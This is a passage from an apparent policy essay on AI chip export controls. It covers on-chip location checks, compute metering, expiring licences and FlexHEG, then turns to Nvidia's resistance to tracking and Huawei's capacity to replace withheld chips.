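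Estimates of the time needed differ more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. The shorter estimate now seems more plausible, at least for a simple version, because researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google's cloud, and Nvidia has its own tool.

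Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, tracks GPU locations using communication delays and other server data. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary alone received roughly 136,000 GPUs. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no date for when neoclouds outside the United States must start using it, according to Voltgrid News.

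Avellar and Grunewald would have the landmarks run by chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD, which have the technical knowledge. CSET would use a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's arrangement looks safer, because a company that measures its own customers' locations may discover that it has to stop selling to some of them. A third party would still need Nvidia's firmware on the chips.

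### Reporting what a chip has done

Enforcing a rule on training runs above a certain size requires evidence of how much computation the chips did. Nvidia's H100 chips already record their arithmetic operations, memory use and power consumption. But as Ansari explains, Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and they aren't secure enough to serve as evidence against an uncooperative owner.

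A secure meter would count a chip's operations and store the total where the owner couldn't change it, and the chip would sign the total at regular intervals. A regulator could then add up the totals for all the chips in a training run without seeing the developer's data or code. The totals wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving users, or which chips had worked together, so the regulator would need other records.

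Cloud companies can already supply some of those records, including measurements of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that used such measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested this approach on customers who try to disguise their work.

Developers could provide more detailed evidence through a method called proof of training. While a model trains, the developer regularly saves its parameters and records the data used between saves. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware on the chip should also compute a hash of the parameters, a short code that changes if they change. The hash by itself reveals almost nothing about the parameters. Later, an inspector picks a stretch of training, repeats it from one saved version and checks whether this produces the next one.

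The inspector needs the model and its data to repeat the training, but the developer may not want to hand them over. Shavit proposes doing the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 5% of the chips in a large data centre took part in an undeclared training run, and each kept an accurate log, a random sample of 60 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Ensuring that the logs are accurate and the comparison is reliable is more difficult, and Shavit left the design of a provably secure and efficient procedure to future work.

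Attestation might eventually cover programs as well as firmware. A developer could then prove that a model had passed a particular safety test without revealing the model. Ansari considers the current technology better suited to a limited task on a single GPU than to a full training run, which can use thousands of them.

### Licences that expire

Meters and location checks produce information that somebody then has to act on. A renewable licence would build enforcement into the chip, which would stop or slow down unless an authority kept renewing the licence.

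James Petrie, a specialist in compute security, has designed one version. It works as follows:

1. The designer builds the authority's public key into the chip. The authority keeps the matching secret key.
2. The chip produces a random number and sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and a fixed amount of work.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the work to its allowance.
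5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the circuits that check the licence stop the parts they control.

The authority would notice a large training run from the number of licences requested, without seeing what the chips compute or knowing anything about the model. Suppose each licence covers 10²¹ operations, which an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would use up in about 29 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100,000 licences.

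Petrie would spread the licence check over thousands of small blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against physical attack.

RAND describes a milder penalty in which a chip without a valid licence keeps running at 1% of its normal performance. It compares this with Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to switch on features of chips they already own. Intel's product shows that a supplier can control a chip's functions after the sale, but not that the control would withstand an owner determined to bypass it.

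Some designs would limit a chip's connections instead of its processing speed. A chip could exchange data quickly with an approved group of chips and only slowly with the rest, so that nobody could assemble a large training cluster without permission. Ansari classifies chips with such limits as speculative and warns that developers are finding ways to train models over much slower connections.

A licence could also depend on the chip's location. IAPS describes chips that stop working, or lose some functions, if nobody can verify where they are. *5G CATS*, one of the newest proposals, combines location verification with enforcement, using 5G networks and an added chip that can act against a device outside its authorized region. Other location systems only report the result of the check and leave enforcement to people.

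Automatic enforcement makes mistakes more harmful. When a location check wrongly flags a chip, an investigator can telephone the owner, but a wrongly refused licence could stop a hospital's servers. A breakdown at the licensing authority could stop many owners' chips at once. The authority's secret key would also be extremely valuable, which is one reason some designs require several governments to sign licences. The Chip Security Act doesn't require automatic enforcement.

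### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine reporting and enforcement in one device. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a series of reports on the idea. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival countries could come to trust such a device.

The manufacturer would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would encrypt it, keep a record and check it against a set of rules. The processor could then block work that broke the rules or sign a statement that the work followed them. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable itself.

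The guarantees are flexible because the rules can change after the chips are sold. One rule might cap the size of a training run, and a later one might require a safety test. Governments could agree that a new rule would take effect only if all of them, or a majority, had signed it.

The guarantee processor could also prove that a chip had not done certain work, such as an undeclared training run. If a chip can perform 100 units of work in a month and the processor has a record of all 100, the chip has no capacity left for anything else that month. An outsider could check this from signed totals, without learning what the declared work was for.

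*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a location check that reveals little about the device. The device can time messages to a landmark without identifying itself, then sign a statement that it is in an allowed area without giving even an approximate position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to a finished flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would take less than a year. It notes that a secure FlexHEG might not need them, since its rules would apply wherever the chip went.

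A country would have good reason to distrust a guarantee processor designed by its rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest using openly published designs that experts from every side can examine. If that isn't enough, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would work only when both gave the same answer.

Someone would also have to make sure that factories followed the approved design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in every 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, rising to about 95% for 3,000 altered devices. An attacker who needed only one or two would probably escape this check, so Aarne and Petrie also propose cameras, staff from several countries and random allocation of devices to customers.

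FlexHEG would be the most useful of these mechanisms, but it is among the furthest from being ready. Its designers are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security. They think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

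### Readiness, cost and chips already sold

Ansari's April 2026 review sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Many of those already available, such as inspections and cloud companies' records, don't need a new function in the chip. The table covers the mechanisms that need one. Its readiness ratings are Ansari's and refer to the most advanced version of each mechanism publicly known at the time.

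| Function | Mechanism | Readiness | Cost | Can existing chips be updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Location by timed messages | Near-term in software | Under $1 million, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year | Yes, at least H100s and later Nvidia chips |
| Monitoring | Secure meter | Needs research | Lowest if it adapts existing counters | Partly, with weak security |
| Verification | Attestation of identity and firmware | Near-term, but needs research to resist determined owners | Basic version already built in | H100s have it, but stronger protection needs new hardware |
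| Verification | Proof of training | Needs research | No firm estimate | Perhaps, through firmware |
| Verification | FlexHEG reports | Needs research | No firm estimate | No, it needs added hardware |
| Enforcement | Expiring licences | Needs research, and politically speculative | About 0.5% of the chip's transistors in Petrie's design | Not with Petrie's design |
| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | Speculative | No firm estimate | No, it needs new chips |

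An update is useful only if owners can't remove it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that the H100 appears to have some protection against removal, but that this protection probably isn't secure enough, so some controls may need new chips.

Chip controls may not need perfect security. Ansari argues that a control should make cheating cost a commercial owner more than complying. Against a government with a specialized laboratory, the realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. This standard is sensible for controls that produce reports, because a regulator can investigate a suspicious report. It is less reassuring for a limit meant to prevent a single dangerous training run, since the evidence might come too late.

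Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip controls, and that widespread use would take another four years. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly sales, it would be about four times its present size after 18 months and 39 times after four years, and none of the chips in it would have the new controls. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these older chips and watching for anyone gathering them into large clusters.

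### What only the designer can supply

Governments can run servers, sign licences and hire inspectors. They can't change what happens inside a finished chip without its designer's help.

| Mechanism | Only the chip designer can supply | Others can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A secret key in each chip, its certificate and a list of genuine firmware | The inspectors who request and judge the reports |
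| Location checks | Firmware that signs replies with the chip's key | Landmark servers, a registry and the distance calculation |
| Workload reports | Secure counters and firmware that records training | A neutral cluster and people to repeat the calculations |
| Expiring licences and connection limits | Circuits that restrict the chip, with the authority's public key built in | The licences and the secret key that signs them |
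| FlexHEG | A chip and packaging that send all data through the guarantee processor | The guarantee processor, enclosure, rules and tests |

Firmware gives a chip's designer particular power over chips already in use. An H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, so a cloud company or a government can't install its own location check unless Nvidia signs the update. This security makes the chip's reports believable, but it also makes regulators depend on Nvidia.

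A law can require a chip designer to add a function, but officials would struggle to judge how well the designer had done it. Aarne and Petrie note that commercial designers rush to release new chips and usually compromise on security testing, and that buyers can't easily notice. Published designs and independent tests would help, especially for the parts that other organizations could build.

Every designer would also have to do this work for its own chips. An update from Nvidia would do nothing to Google's TPUs.

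## Why do suppliers resist built-in controls, and when would they accept them?

Nvidia could add location checks to many chips already in use with a software update, and running the system for a year would cost less than the company's revenue from 15 minutes of business. But Nvidia and its trade associations have fought legislation that would require such checks. Nvidia's public objections are mostly about security, but it also worries about losing foreign customers who think the US government can watch or switch off their chips.

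### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for about two months when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. According to Transformer, the bill appears to have fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns. Nvidia responded in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said that its chips did not have, and should never have, backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely).

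Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who learned to operate it could stop every chip that had one. Its GPUs run in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so stopping them could be deadly. Nvidia compares the idea to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

This is a strong argument against remote disabling, but it mostly doesn't apply to location checks, because a chip that fails one keeps running. An attacker who broke into the system might learn where chips are or make them appear to be elsewhere, but couldn't turn them off.

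The location data could still be sensitive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the bill, points out that the US military and allied governments use the same chips as everyone else, so a flaw could expose their sites. Supporters reply that the checks locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would hold the data, and that operators already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's power use.

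That eases concern about a single reading more than concern about a complete register. CSET recommends that one organization know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales. Such a register would help investigators, but it would also be an attractive target for spies.

New software can also contain mistakes, even if it uses a chip's existing attestation functions. But Nvidia already has to protect a comparable secret, the key that signs its firmware, which could be used to do a great deal of damage if stolen.

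Opponents also say that security mechanisms would need extra components and power, and would slow the chips down. This could be true of a guarantee processor that inspects all of a chip's data, but it seems implausible for a mechanism that only has the chip sign a short message from time to time.

### What the bill excludes

The Chip Security Act says it must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working, or limit it, outside an approved area.

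The act's kill-switch clause prevents officials from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a company from building one or Congress from requiring one later. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

Nvidia had some reason to worry that the government would later require built-in controls. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the original Senate bill directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the government could have required features such as throttling, which slows a chip down, within two years.

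The objection to kill switches was a fair criticism of where the original bill might lead, but it is a poor reason to reject location checks under the current wording. A supplier might still oppose the checks because it expects the next law to go further. Once every chip reports its location, an official could more easily propose disabling chips that are in the wrong place.

### The Clipper Chip

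Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. The government kept copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Each call carried a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that helped them find the right key.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design that let a caller keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The caller could do this by sending a fake access field that passed the chip's check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor, which is not what Blaze showed.

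The flaw therefore illustrates the risk of evasion better than the risk of hacking. A location system could fail in the same way if smugglers copied a chip's key and used another machine to respond in its place. That would make the location checks less useful, but it wouldn't let anyone read the customer's data.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act stress how a location check differs from the Clipper Chip. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to private conversations, used secret algorithms and needed new hardware, none of which a location check requires.

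Clipper's commercial failure is more relevant to Nvidia. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip. The government had made it voluntary, so phone makers could leave it out and buyers could choose phones without it. A supplier that adds an unpopular control on its own also risks losing buyers to products without one.

### Who controls the software?

Nvidia doesn't object to all tracking. In the same post it defended phone features such as "find my phone", arguing that optional software the user controls isn't a hardware backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this defense in support of the bill and says that the chip's owner would control the location software.

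But supporters of the bill can't fully promise both user control and reliable enforcement, because a chip's owner may be the smuggler. Software that owners can switch off won't catch the dishonest ones, although a chip that stops responding would give investigators a reason to visit. If owners can't switch it off, Nvidia can no longer rely on its distinction to answer the complaint that someone other than the owner controls its chips.

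One compromise is to make cooperation a condition of the sale. The customer could still turn the software off, but would then have to accept an inspection or lose future deliveries. This works best while chips are scarce, because the customer has few other suppliers to buy from.

### What distrust could cost

The servers and software for location checks are cheap, so their cost can't explain much of the resistance. Lost sales could.

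In the earlier example, one chip maker sold to very many AI developers. The most that any user would pay for a unit of AI services was 100, and the chip maker earned 2,500. If customers trust its chips less and this maximum, a, falls to 95, the chip maker earns w(95 − w) at a chip price of w. Its best price is then 47.5, which brings in 2,256, almost 10% less than before.

The chip maker's profit falls by nearly twice as much as the 5% fall in willingness to pay, because it sells 5% less compute and also charges 5% less for it. In general, its profit is a²/4.

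| Highest willingness to pay | Chip maker's profit | Loss | Market growth needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 0% | 0% |
| 99 | 2,450 | 2% | 2% |
| 95 | 2,256 | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| 90 | 2,025 | 19% | 23.5% |

American buyers may not care whether the US government knows where their chips are. About 28% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to other countries. If willingness to pay fell by 5% among those customers alone, total profit would fall by about 2.7%. Nvidia, whose gross profit is running at almost $350 billion a year, would lose more than $9 billion a year. Even a 0.01% fall in willingness to pay abroad would lose it about $19 million a year, more than the highest estimate of the cost of running the servers.

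A shortage makes the loss smaller. With only 25 units to sell, the chip maker in the example would earn 1,750 instead of 1,875, a fall of less than 7%. If it was already charging less than buyers would pay, as Huang says Nvidia does, it might lose nothing, because the next customer in the queue would buy the chips at the same price.

### Is there evidence of distrust?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much less customers would pay for a chip that reports its location. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero.

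China's behaviour is the easiest evidence for opponents of tracking to cite. Tom's Hardware noted in March 2026 that Chinese officials were wary of Nvidia's chips when they only suspected tracking. But the officials also wanted developers to switch to Huawei, and security fears gave them a convenient reason. In January 2026 China let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Either the fears had faded or China's need for chips outweighed them.

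Chinese buyers' reactions are also a poor guide to how buyers elsewhere would react. Location checks are meant to keep chips out of China, so Chinese buyers have reason to dislike them. A data centre in Brazil or Malaysia that has nothing to hide may not mind the checks, especially if they reduce its paperwork.

Foreign customers have other reasons to distrust American suppliers, including export rules that change from year to year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that broad restrictions push countries towards Chinese technology. If tracking led to fewer restrictions, it might make American chips more attractive overall.

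Better evidence may come from Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. American neoclouds are exempt, so if the foreign ones start ordering less or demanding discounts, distrust would be a plausible cause. However, while chips are scarce, foreign neoclouds may accept a condition they would otherwise refuse.

### Signs of willingness

The industry has publicly questioned whether location checks are practical. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called for a thorough review of feasibility and standards before any law. In March 2026, the association described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

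Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. As a sponsor, Foster has an interest in making chip tracking sound easy, but Nvidia's later decision to require its own tool supports his account.

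Trade groups also want developers to prove the technology "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the companies that could deploy the technology are the ones asking for the proof. CSET suggests a more reasonable approach, in which each company would choose its own method at first, and BIS could require whichever worked best after a test period.

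Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. The company told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor: Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A year later, Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

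The technology may have improved during that year, but Nvidia's political position had changed far more. The company announced the new requirement the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Congress was also close to passing the Chip Security Act. By acting first, Nvidia could hope to influence what the law required and keep control of the system.

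Google reportedly went further much earlier. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google tracks its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security. This shows that a large company finds tracking practical and worth paying for, but not that customers accept it, because Google was tracking equipment in its own buildings. Google now sells TPUs to other companies, and those sales could show whether buyers will accept the same tracking.

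### Who gains from a mandate?

In June 2026 six companies that sell tracking technology endorsed the Chip Security Act, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They know the technology well, but a mandate would also bring them customers. The same is true of GeoComply, which sells location checks and helped write *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper in favour of the bill. Companies on both sides have money at stake, so claims that outsiders can test deserve more weight.

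Honest neoclouds and resellers could gain too. At present, a careful neocloud in Malaysia may look much like a front company. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that location reports would reduce honest firms' compliance costs by letting them prove that their chips hadn't gone to a restricted buyer.

The public cost is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add $12 million to federal spending between 2026 and 2031.

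A mandate appeals to chip designers mainly because it also binds their American rivals. Suppose a foreign customer would pay 100 for an American chip without tracking, 95 for the same chip with tracking and 60 for a Huawei chip. If only Nvidia adds tracking, it has to charge 5 less than AMD to keep the customer. If the law requires both companies to add it, AMD loses that advantage, and the customer would still pay more for either company's chip than for Huawei's.

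Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the technology already exists but lacks a mandatory common standard. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered an amendment to the bill that would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for companies to adopt the mechanisms.

A US mandate wouldn't apply to Huawei. In the example, the mandate reduces the discount Huawei must offer relative to an American supplier to win the customer from 40 to 35. That makes little difference while Huawei's chips are much worse and it has few to spare for export. But if its chip improved until it was worth 97, the customer would prefer it to a tracked American chip at the same price. Nvidia's argument about foreign competition is weak today but could become much stronger.

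Some customers who distrust American chips would distrust Chinese ones even more, which would limit Huawei's gains. The United States could also ask allies to adopt the same requirement, though this wouldn't affect what Chinese companies sell.

### Trading controls for market access

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have offered suppliers a bargain in which the government lets them sell to more places if they accept tracking. In March 2026 the bill's lead sponsors told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that better checks would help American companies "open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). A 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives opened with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, a goal Nvidia shares.

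The value of this bargain to a supplier depends on how much distrust the tracking causes. If buyers' willingness to pay fell by 5%, the market would have to grow by about 11% to make up for it. If it fell by 1%, growth of 2% would be enough. New markets are worth less during a shortage, because the supplier has no spare chips to send to them.

China is the largest closed market, but location checks can't justify opening it. The United States restricts sales there because of what Chinese buyers might do with the chips, and confirming that a chip is in Shanghai doesn't address that concern.

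The bargain makes more sense for countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where BIS now requires licences because it fears diversion. BIS could waive the licence for data centres whose chips pass regular checks. BIS would still need to know who was renting the chips, so the waiver would also have to depend on customer checks.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a similar exchange for AI models. Governments would let developers keep publishing open-weight models, and safeguards would go into the hardware that runs them. Chip suppliers should like the first half, since free models bring them customers. But the proposal relies partly on FlexHEG, which is years from being ready. Controls in data-centre chips also wouldn't reach the smaller open models that, as Gomes notes, people can already run on ordinary computers.

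Any such exchange also requires the supplier to trust the government. Tracking software is hard to withdraw once it is a standard requirement, while an official can cancel an export permission in a day. After what happened with the H20, a supplier would be sensible to insist that the same regulation create both the tracking requirement and the wider permission.

The government also takes a risk, because it can't recall chips if the location checks turn out to be easy to fool. The more chips it allows into a country it doesn't fully trust, the more it will want a way to disable them. A deal that allows enough exports to win suppliers over could therefore lead the government to demand kill switches again.

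## Would chip restrictions work if every supplier cooperated?

Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, but its arguments for doing so could still be right. If China can build powerful AI without American chips, export controls would fail even if every supplier obeyed them and nobody smuggled chips. Jensen Huang made that case in his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side.

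### The case for and against selling to China

Huang told Patel that China already had enough compute to do whatever American officials feared. He said it made 60% of the world's mainstream chips and had so much spare electricity that some data centres stood empty with the power already connected. American companies need efficient chips because electricity is scarce in the United States, but a Chinese company could use several older chips in place of each new one. He called the 7-nanometre chips that China can make "essentially Hopper", the generation of Nvidia chips on which developers had trained most current models.

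He also argued that algorithms matter more than hardware. He estimated that transistors improve by about 25% a year, while better computer science can bring a tenfold gain, and that China has half of the world's AI researchers.

Huang's third argument was that if Nvidia can't sell in China, developers there will tune their models for Huawei's chips. China publishes more open models than any other country, and countries that adopt them may then buy the hardware that runs them best. He still wanted American customers to get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers, and did not ask for unlimited sales.

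Patel replied that any extra compute helps, because a developer can use it to train a better model or run more copies of one. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic reached that level first and initially shared the model only with selected companies, so they could repair their software. If a rival gets a dangerous ability later, everyone else has time to prepare. A rival with fewer chips might also run only a thousand automated hackers instead of a million.

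Huang's point about electricity also supports Patel's case. If China has buildings with power but no chips, it can use every chip it buys immediately.

Patel also noticed a tension in Huang's position. Huang said that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips because the chips were better, but also that China would do the same things without them. Huang answered that people take the only choice they have. That's true, but it doesn't settle how much they lose by it. If Huawei builds an equivalent chip for every one that Nvidia withholds, the restriction only shifts sales to Huawei. If Huawei can't build any more than it already does, the restriction reduces China's compute by the full amount withheld.

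### How much compute can China make?

Epoch AI has estimated what Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can produce. The table compares Huawei's 2026 figures with Nvidia's. The speeds are for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip at 4-bit precision, in operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |
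| Memory speed of one chip | 4,000 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |

Huawei ships a lot of chips, as Huang said, but they provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Even with the most favorable estimates for Huawei in Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is only 6%. The Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which went on sale in 2022, so calling Chinese chips "essentially Hopper" overstates their performance.

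With its current mix of models, Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia's output this year, roughly 37.5 million more than it is making. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't make up for that shortfall.

Huawei does better at connecting chips. Its next system will link up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's fastest network joins 72. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because all 72 Nvidia chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, whereas data crossing Huawei's system has to share links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this matters. Good software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, so a large system could partly make up for weak processors.

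Huawei's biggest shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Huang told Patel that China had "plenty" of an older type, but much of it was foreign. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. It estimates that of this year's 1.5 million Ascends, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, 750,000 use a slower type that China can make, and only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

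Even the 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that third-quarter revenue at CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was up 613% on a year earlier. But part of that increase came from higher prices during a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory, so revenue is a poor guide to how soon CXMT can supply Huawei.

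Prices support the view that memory is scarce. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters, Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed the 950DT cost $20,000 when it calculated that the B300, at $40,000, offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At Huawei's new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much memory speed per dollar, a measure on which the two chips had been level.

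Huang's case is stronger for processors. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends. (A die is one piece of silicon, and an Ascend 950 needs two.) But SMIC also makes chips for other customers, and Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC.

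Competition for SMIC's capacity may soon increase. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could have an advanced chip made abroad without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. The rule that restricted remote access also closed this route. 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, mentions unconfirmed reports that TSMC has paused affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Many of these chips are for phones and cars. If their designers turn to Chinese factories, they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines.

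Chip restrictions won't keep China's output small forever. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, worth over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of that forecast. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would be far less than Nvidia makes that year but more than half of what Nvidia makes now.

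Huawei can't replace most of the chips that Nvidia withholds for the next few years. A shortage of memory limits its output much more than a lack of customers does. Epoch AI studied only Huawei, but other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, need the same scarce memory.

China also starts with less, because it has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Huang told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. That was a large exaggeration, and if true, it would have undermined his claim that China already had plenty.

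### Did earlier sales keep Chinese customers?

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers for years. By 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero", while Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips. Nvidia has since made some licensed sales, but its position in China is still much weaker than it was.

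Nvidia's Chinese customers didn't leave by choice, so their departure doesn't prove that lock-in failed. The US government restricted what Nvidia could sell, and Chinese regulators told companies not to buy some of what remained. When Chinese developers can choose, they still seem to prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

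One failed training run doesn't show that nobody can train a leading model on Chinese chips, and Huawei has improved its hardware since. Chinese labs are also using domestic chips more and more. These chips are better suited to running a finished model than to training one, because running a model depends more on memory speed, where Huawei's Ascend chips are more competitive.

The mechanism behind Huang's argument about a rival ecosystem is real. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading developers pushed it to its limits and reported what went wrong. If Chinese labs have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find the faults in its CANN software, and Huawei can fix them. Chinese labs may also share more about their models with Huawei than secretive American labs share with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks that this process has begun but hasn't gone far.

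Sales of H200s don't appear to be changing China's drive to replace American technology, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The memo cites reports that China approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of domestic chips. This policy can relieve a shortage without letting companies become dependent on American chips. Engineers may be locked in to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, but the government can still require their companies to buy domestic chips.

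Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without holding back Chinese rivals. Huang replied that people can switch cars easily, but that computing platforms such as Intel's x86 are very hard to replace. Huang is right about the difference, but it applies more to the thousands of smaller companies without engineers to spare than to frontier labs. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and a large Chinese lab could presumably learn to use two kinds of chip.

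Huang's prediction about exports also depends on Huawei having chips to export. As long as Huawei can't meet demand in China, it can hardly supply India, Africa and the Middle East. That could change in the 2030s, when a decade of forced practice might have given it good software and large factories. His argument is therefore better as a warning about the long run than as a reason to sell now.

Restrictions on chips and restrictions on the means of making them also affect Huawei in opposite ways. Huawei gains customers and can charge more when Nvidia can't sell in China, but it struggles to supply those customers when ASML can't ship its best machines and Samsung can't ship its best memory. Most of the evidence that China can't replace Nvidia's chips is really evidence that restrictions on the means of making chips work.

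### Better algorithms shrink the task

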